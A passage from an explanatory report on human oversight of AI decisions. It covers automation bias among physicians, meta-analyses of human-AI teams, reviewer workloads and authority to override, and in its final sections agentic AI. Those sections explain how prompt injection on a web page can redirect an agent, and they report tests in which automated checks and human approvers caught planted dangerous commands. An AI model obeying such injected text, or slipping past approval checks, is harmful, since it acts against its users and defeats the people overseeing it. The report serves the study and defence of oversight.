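Assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Across all six cases, the average score was 84.9% in the group that received only unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group for which half the recommendations were altered to contain errors. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the unaltered cases, the errors must have lowered its scores on the altered ones by roughly 28 points.

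The physicians had been taught to check and were free to ignore the model, but wrong recommendations still misled many of them. Laws that require people to remain aware of automation bias may therefore achieve less than their drafters hope. But the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the effect of wrong information in general rather than a special tendency to trust machines. An experiment cited in *Augmentation or erosion* supports their view. The same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A fair test of automation bias in particular would need such a comparison, which the trial lacked.

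People may follow plausible advice from any source, not only from AI. This makes little difference to patients, since a wrong diagnosis does the same harm either way, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If so, warnings about the failings of AI address only part of the problem, and replacing the AI with a human adviser who is wrong just as often would not help. An AI system can still be more dangerous than a mistaken colleague because it can repeat the same error in thousands of cases.

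### When the combination does better

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It looked for synergy, where the pair outperforms each partner working alone. It reported the 370 results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

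On the measures in these experiments, people did better on average with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks:

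| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI, and their interventions removed some of its advantage. This supports the critics' objection to having people supervise systems that outperform them.

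The kind of task also mattered. When people and AI chose between fixed options together, they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created something together, such as a text or an image, they did better on average (g = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, too few to establish whether this works better.

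These averages may not apply to every reviewer. Results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers rather than professionals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the experiments predate the most capable language models and that many used simple classifiers. An average score also gives all errors equal weight. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy but catches the rare catastrophic output may still be worth having, and most experiments would not detect this benefit.

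Later syntheses mostly agree that people perform better with help from AI, but that it is harder for them to outperform the AI alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that clinicians benefited from AI, but that the two together rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel and colleagues) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that physicians with language models performed slightly better than physicians without them (g = 0.20). *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone in the studies that also tested it.

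*Augmentation or erosion* summarises a trial in which fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, half of the physicians with access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that did better than they did on these cases. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not investigate the reason.

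Humans sometimes make better decisions than AI. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports a randomised trial in which judges received risk scores when deciding whether to impose cash bail. The scores did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, but replacing the judges with the scores or with a language model would have made them less accurate. Although human-AI combinations often disappoint, that would not have justified removing the judges in this case.

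### Remedies

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from two popular measures, showing the AI's confidence and explaining its output. Evidence for other remedies is mixed, partly because they address different parts of the reviewer's task.

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's output can protect their independent view, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps. Xu and colleagues found that people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming an opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* also cites experiments in which making an initial decision reduced over-reliance. But Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit, and in the clinical studies that Liu and colleagues combined, clinicians gained more from seeing the case and the output together than from judging first.

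These findings can be partly reconciled. A person who has committed to an answer may resist wrong and correct advice equally, so judging first should help most when the system is often wrong and the person is competent to judge. With a very accurate system, judging first may mainly preserve the person's mistakes. It also doesn't resolve which answer to trust when the person and the system disagree, which is where the physicians in the heart-sound experiment failed.

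Another option is to take that decision away from the reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent human and AI judgements instead of giving people AI advice. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and each of two people is right 80% of the time. The system and one person answer separately, and the second person decides when they disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated, this procedure is right about 93% of the time and needs the second person in only 26% of cases. But if the system is right 98% of the time and each person 85%, the procedure is right about 97% of the time, which is worse than the system alone. It also loses much of its value if the system and both people rely on the same misleading evidence.

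Showing a system's uncertainty could help reviewers decide which outputs to check closely, provided that the system is less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with several AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated correct from incorrect answers. It measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When this chance rose by 10 percentage points, the human-AI team's gain over the better partner alone rose by about 2 points. This may help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no benefit on average, since some of the systems may have shown confidence figures that were poor guides to their errors.

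Explanations can also fail to expose errors, because a good explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined studies with 7,706 participants and found that explanations added little to AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, explanations that contrast the answer with an alternative reduce over-reliance but make people reject more correct advice.

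People may need practice before they can use an explanation well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers from the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned whether they had been right. When participants received explanations and then learned the correct answer, the human and AI together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30). When they received explanations but no feedback, the two together did worse than the better of them alone (g = −0.31).

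The first of those estimates comes from only 24 results and could be zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because reviewers who never find out which outputs were wrong can hardly learn to recognise them. Feedback is feasible where the truth soon becomes known, as when a biopsy shows whether a lump is cancer, but much less feasible in a housing office.

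The most encouraging recent result comes from prompting reviewers to look more closely at particular outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to one of two displays. Each physician assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of three other language models' scores for the recommendation.

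The group with the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 to 13.9. The group received both prompts together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Besides reminding physicians to think, the traffic light gave them a second opinion from other AI models. This may be useful, but it makes the physicians' performance depend partly on whether those models can detect the error.

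The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models might detect these more easily than mistakes ChatGPT made by itself. If all four models had learned the same false claim from similar training data, the light would be green and might increase the physician's trust in a wrong answer. A harder test would use errors that the models make naturally.

Planted errors could also serve as a routine check on reviewers. An organisation would occasionally insert an output it knew to be wrong, record whether the reviewer corrected it, and intervene before it affected anyone. This would directly estimate the catch rate and expose reviewers to errors more often. It might also make them suspicious of correct outputs, so the organisation would need to measure how often they wrongly overrode those too. The experiments described above used planted errors to measure detection but did not test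 whether planting them regularly improves it.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes mandatory test sets in UK breast screening, each with mammograms from 60 patients, that readers assess as part of routine quality assurance. These sets test how well a person reads images. To test oversight of an AI system, they would have to include its outputs, some of them wrong. Even then, readers who know they are being tested may be more careful than when they are working through a long list of routine cases.

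### Whether people lose the skill to check

All these remedies assume that reviewers can still judge a case themselves, an ability that long use of AI could weaken. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during the procedure. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

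According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so the cause remains uncertain. Patients who had an unassisted colonoscopy after the software was introduced may have differed from those who had one before, or detection may have varied with the season. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive without it rather than less skilled. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts. *Augmentation or erosion*, whose searches ran to August 2026, found no other study that directly measured loss of skill after medical AI came into use.

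The possible loss of skill has to be weighed against the benefit of the software when it is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of colonoscopies with similar software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. A clinic that always has a working system could therefore find more adenomas even if its doctors became somewhat worse without it. The loss of skill would become a problem when the system failed and the doctors had to take over, or when they had to notice that it was missing growths they could no longer find so well themselves.

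Regular work without AI might preserve the skill. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that recording an independent judgement before seeing the output could help preserve it, although this takes extra time and did not improve accuracy in their experiment. The colonoscopy study did not test such a measure. *Augmentation or erosion* proposes periodic audits of how clinicians perform without AI, which would at least show a hospital whether its reviewers could still detect an error if they looked for one.

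## Whether reviewers have the time, authority and reason to intervene

A reviewer can notice a wrong output and still let it through. They may have many more cases to finish that day, need a manager's signature to change anything, expect trouble if their correction is mistaken, or favor the wrong decision. Most of this depends on the employer, even though the reviewer signs off on the output.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the working conditions employers should provide for reviewers. These include enough time for each case, freedom to override the system without fear of the consequences, training that uses examples of the system's failures, and stable jobs with reasonable hours. The paper supports this list mainly with cases in which oversight failed. Such cases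 show what can go wrong when a condition is missing, but not how much an organisation would gain by adding it.

### Time for each case

Suppose a housing reviewer has six hours a day to check outputs. That allows 12 minutes per case for 30 cases, but only three for 120. If it takes ten minutes to open a file and compare the income figures with the payslips, they can check all 30 cases but only 36 of the 120. If they choose those 36 at random and approve the rest unread, they will catch at most about 30% of the errors, however skilled they are, yet the office's records would still show that a person reviewed every case.

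How long a check takes depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS points out that a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is breaking the law. Social media moderators often have only seconds to make the harder kind of judgement about a post that software has flagged.

People short of time have to choose what to check. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for points the system was likely to have awarded wrongly, concentrated on borderline marks, or picked tests that were easy and enjoyable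 to grade. Picking easy tests may make the job more bearable, but the system is presumably less likely to have marked these tests wrongly.

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. The software involved, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checked whether the procedure on a claim matched the patient's diagnosis, but it was not a learning system. Doctors signed off on the denials.

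At that speed, the 300,000 denials would have taken the doctors about 100 hours. Spending one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 15 doctors. If ProPublica's figure is right, the doctors can't have read the patients' records in most of these cases. We can't tell from that figure how many denials were wrong, because a simple rule can give the right answer without anyone checking it.

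Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory". According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, the company says that PxDx review takes place only after treatment, so no patient is denied care. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay may still face an unexpected bill. Cigna also says that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, and that the insurance claims in the lawsuit did not, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

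In that lawsuit, filed in California in July 2023, patients allege that Cigna rejected claims without the individual review that state law requires. In March 2025, the judge allowed part of the case to proceed but held that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to support their claim for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He allowed them to amend that claim. He also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports.

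Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) also mentions a similar class action in Connecticut and an earlier order that set the California trial for 30 November 2027. As of late August 2026, the allegations about how Cigna's doctors reviewed claims had not come to trial.

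### When a company doubles its output

AI tools have put similar pressure on people who review software, because a tool can write code much faster than a colleague can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code.

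| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's number of pull requests more than tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Together, the figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Towards the end of the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

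This might not matter if the code remained just as good. Reverts undo an earlier change, often because it caused a problem, and their share of pull requests fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Flat revert rates can't show that review still catches as many errors. A faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. If the share of faulty changes rises from 2% to 4%, but developers revert only a quarter of them instead of half, the revert rate stays at 1% while the faulty changes left in the program rise from 1% to 3% of all changes. Revert rates also leave out security holes that nobody has found yet and code that works but is hard to maintain.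 The merge rate is an even weaker guide to quality, since reviewers can keep it high by approving more bad changes.

The strain on reviewers apparently came from the number of changes, and they do not seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for their size, the AI-written ones were about as likely as others to receive a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

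Studies of other projects disagree on how closely people review AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four of five coding agents drew more comments than changes by people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Comments and formal approvals are imperfect measures of review, because a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to say.

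A company could limit the number of cases per reviewer and slow the system down when reviewers reach that limit. This would protect the time for each case, but the company would lose some of the speed it wanted from the AI. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. The EDPS discusses having people review a sample of decisions when there are too many to check them all. This gives reviewers more time for each decision, but an error outside the sample may go unnoticed, and one inside it may have harmed someone before it is reviewed. None of these studies tested whether reviewers caught more errors under a caseload limit or a rule of this kind.

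### Authority to override

Reviewers can intervene only if they are allowed to change the output, however much time they have. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what support they received. Advisers could officially change someone's category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers also had too much work and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm.

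When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school-leavers' grades in 2020, an external advisory group could discuss the algorithm but had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more freedom and often used it well. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and the call worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

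A technical fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, partly because database searches wrongly returned zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have displayed. Running this experiment deliberately would be unethical, so the fault offered a rare view of how trained staff respond to wrong scores in real cases.

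The workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Their choices also seem to have been sound, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports in this range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other reports investigated.

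They were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. What the caller said may have justified some of these investigations, so 57% is not an error rate. But if the workers had reliably recognised the mistaken labels, the gap between the two figures would probably have been larger.

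De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could hear the call and look up the original records, which were often correct even when the tool's inputs were not. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so people hired later might do worse. The study could not test either explanation. It also measured errors against the score the model should have produced, which could itself be a poor prediction of what would happen to a child.

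Discretion worked less well among US judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations than the algorithm would have made, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

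The difference may be partly because the call workers were correcting a broken calculation and could see the right data, whereas the judges had to improve on an algorithm that worked as intended. The results also vary between courts. In the randomised bail trial in the previous section, replacing judges with risk scores would have made decisions less accurate.

Overrides can also be unfair. Albright (2019), as summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges making bail decisions in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties were also more likely to follow the recommendations. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the state introduced the scores.

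An organisation can protect its reviewers' authority by writing down their right to override, forbidding managers to veto overrides in general, and explaining when an override is appropriate. In the Allegheny study, workers still declined about a third of the investigations labelled mandatory, which suggests that requiring a supervisor's approval need not eliminate discretion. However, nobody compared this rule with one that let workers decide alone.

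The findings about judges suggest a more selective approach. An organisation could let reviewers override freely if their past overrides turned out well, and ask for a second opinion on other reviewers' overrides. This would require reliable information about outcomes, which is hard to get. When a judge detains someone, for example, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court if released.

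### What it costs to disagree

Even reviewers with full authority may find it easier to agree with the system, because accepting an output might take one click, while rejecting it could require a written explanation, a phone call and a conversation with a manager. The EDPS notes that people also hesitate to override a system because its recommendation may later prove correct.

Suppose a housing reviewer is 60% sure that a proposed refusal is wrong, and that wrongly refusing someone is as harmful as wrongly approving them. The reviewer should override the refusal. But if their manager treats a mistaken override as five times as serious as wrongly accepting the system's answer, the reviewer is personally better off accepting it unless they are more than 83% sure it is wrong. Few cases are that clear, so this office would get few overrides even from reviewers who notice errors and care about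 the applicants.

Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that deferring to AI can be a rational response to time pressure, productivity targets and managers who expect agreement. If he is right, training reviewers to resist automation bias will leave much of the problem unsolved. His article is an opinion piece and does not test workplace incentives. His argument is consistent with the EDPS's account of Robodebt, in which many employees processed debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded quantity over accuracy.

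An employer could make it easier for reviewers to disagree with the system by counting the time they spend on it as productive work and dropping targets that reward speed alone. It could also ask reviewers for a short reason when they accept some outputs, so that agreeing would no longer always be the quickest option. These measures follow from the diagnosis, but the sources include no trial of them.

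Monitoring how often people override a system's recommendations is easier and could reveal that they have stopped exercising judgement. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this rate may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers make their own judgements.

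The rate at which officers follow a system doesn't show how well they catch its errors. Suppose a system with yes-or-no outputs is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. One group of officers overrides exactly the 50 wrong outputs, and another overrides 50 at random. Both groups follow the system 95% of the time, but the first corrects every error, while the second corrects two or three and introduces about 47 new ones. To tell the groups apart, an auditor has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases, including some in which the officers agreed with the system.

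Planting errors, as described in the previous section, is a more direct check, and airports already do it. X-ray screening software occasionally adds a fictional threat to the image of a real bag and immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS suggests that this technique, called Threat Image Projection, could also keep people attentive when they oversee automated decisions. It would measure whether reviewers act on errors as well as notice them, if overriding the system took as much effort in the test as it usually does. The EDPS does not report a trial of it for that purpose.

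### What reviewers want

Reviewers with time, authority and nothing to lose may still share the system's bias, or have a different one. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend money to.

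The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. One group of professionals decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a third from a "fair" system that used neither. The researchers told the second group that relying on its system could lead them to discriminate.

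Despite this warning, participants were as willing to take advice from the discriminatory system as from the fair one, though neither influenced them much. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their own preferences mattered just as much with either system as without one, so human oversight did not remove the system's discrimination or stop the professionals from adding their own.

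The experiment rewarded participants for choosing applicants who performed well, not for being fair. Most participants would have earned more by following either system in full than they did through their own choices, so correcting the discriminatory system could cost them money. Real employers may create the same conflict between reward and fairness. In follow-up interviews, participants said they represented their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The interviews included only 13 volunteers, and the main experiment took place online with simplified profiles, so neither shows how often such conflicts affect real hiring or lending.

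The experiment tested only one remedy, the fair system, whose designers removed gender and nationality from the inputs. This reduced gender bias more than asking people to oversee the biased system did. It also lowered the system's measured accuracy, from about 91% to 85% for hiring and from 92% to 85% for lending, although the researchers had no separate data to confirm those figures. Input control can therefore prevent some discrimination that reviewers would let through, but it can't remove the reviewers' own biases from the decision.

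To address those biases, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases. Participants had asked for more guidance and feedback, but the experiment did not test whether either would make their choices fairer.

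Another proposal is to have more than one person review important decisions. Under what the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle, a second person either checks the first person's decision or judges the case without knowing what the first decided. The EDPS also presents Laux's (2023) proposal to build distrust of reviewers into institutions, for example by limiting how long reviewers serve and having groups make decisions. The EDPS concedes that a group isn't necessarily more competent than an individual.

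Two reviewers who each independently catch 60% of errors will together catch 84%, if either can stop an output. But reviewers who share a bias will tend to miss the same errors. In the hiring experiment, Germans generally preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, so adding a second reviewer of the same nationality might have changed little. An office would need to choose reviewers who are likely to disagree for good reasons, and let them judge separately before they talk. With the same number of staff, having two people read every case halves the time each can spend on it, so the office might reserve double review for refusals and other decisions that would be hard to reverse.

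## When the system gathers its own inputs and acts on its own outputs

A housing reviewer sees one output per application, and the system does nothing more with that application until the reviewer responds. An AI agent instead works on a task over many steps, using software tools to gather information and take actions. It may produce dozens of outputs before anyone looks at one, and most of them become its next inputs.

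### An order for twelve chairs

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to order 12 desk chairs for at most £2,500 and to tell the team when they will arrive. The manager wrote this first input and knows what it says. The agent then finds the delivery address in a shared folder, searches the web and reads several shops' pages. One page lists a suitable chair at £190. The agent records a total of £2,280, notes that the order is within budget, pays with the office's card and emails the team a delivery date.

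The listed price excludes 20% sales tax, so the chairs cost £2,736. The agent's only mistake was misreading the page. Every later step was reasonable given the note that the order was within budget, and the agent never checked the page again.

The manager lost control of the inputs when the search began, because from then on the agent chose what to read, and then lost control of the outputs at the checkout, where an output took effect as a payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes this process as a loop from data to a model, an agent, an action and then new data. In this case the new data is the shop's confirmation page, which the agent uses to write the email. Nobody could have checked that page before the task started, because it didn't exist yet.

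An approval request restores some control over outputs. If the agent stops at the checkout and asks whether to order 12 chairs for £2,280, the manager decides whether to pay. They would probably notice if the request said 120 chairs, but they are much less likely to notice the missing tax, because the request repeats the agent's figure and doesn't show the shop's page. Approval also comes too late for anything the agent has already done, such as entering the office's contact details on three other shops' websites.

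According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an approver would have to follow an agent's plans, written reasoning, choice of tools and exchanges with other programs to do better. These appear quickly and in several places, and some change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. The Internet Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents* adds that approval prompts and pause buttons work only if users recognise a mistake and step in before its consequences spread.

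### Text that a model can take for an instruction

A page can contain errors, and it can also change what the agent tries to do. A language model receives the manager's request and the shop's page as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next. Nothing in that process firmly separates instructions from material the agent is only supposed to read. If the page tells customers to email a list of staff to the warehouse, a person would wonder whether this applied to them, but an agent might do it. The shop may have meant no harm. When someone writes such text to redirect an agent, security specialists call it prompt injection.

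*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older weakness in which databases treat submitted data as commands. Programmers can fix the older problem by keeping data and commands apart, but language models have no such separation to enforce. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk should consider not using a language model for that purpose.

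OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) likewise calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. The company still expected to keep lowering the risk by searching for weaknesses itself and retraining its browser agent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble attempts to manipulate people. These are harder to filter out because a misleading request can look ordinary and contain no suspicious phrases.

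In May 2026, the Australian cyber-security agency ASD's ACSC and five counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies warn that agents inherit this weakness from the models inside them, and that every added tool or data source gives an attacker another way in. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Ordering chairs might qualify, but not if the agent can also read personnel files.

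More recent tests are encouraging, within limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company, which develops the Claude models, commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models when an automated check reviewed their actions. But the attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, a small sample of what an agent might read. The attempts also succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, against the company's latest models without the additional safeguards, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the check's effectiveness. Anthropic still says that the check does not eliminate risk.

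### How often people approve

When Anthropic introduced the automated check in March 2026, Claude Code, its agent for programmers, asked permission by default for every command and every file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August figures.

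A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are for harmless, routine commands. To find out how people respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

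The testers refused the command in only 143 of the 1,053 cases, while the automated check blocked it in 937. Using both would have stopped 943, because the testers refused only six that the check would have allowed.

| | People approving each action | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands stopped | 13.6% | 89% |
| Stopped early in a session | about 17% | about the same throughout |
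| Stopped after 50 or more earlier requests | about 5% | about the same throughout |
| Flagged real sessions with serious harm the user had not explicitly requested | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people no longer reading requests after the first few dozen. Testers who received more requests may also have worked differently from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. People might be more careful with their own projects than in a test with nothing at stake, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users.

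The figures from real sessions are weaker evidence. They come only from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and another model graded the harm. Users chose whether to approve actions manually, so those who did may have been doing different work from those who didn't.

As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to approve fewer of its actions individually but interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 or more sessions, that share exceeded 40%, and the interruption rate rose from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users may have learned to watch for signs of trouble rather than read each request. The figures don't show whether they noticed more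 of the agent's mistakes.

The trend is less reassuring where people still review each result. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As people spent longer using the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Agents may have improved over the same period, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

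### Replacing the approver

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to another model. Some actions, such as reading files, go ahead without any check. For the rest, a quick filter flags those that look dangerous, and a slower analysis checks the flagged actions again. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, this second check reduced the share of harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

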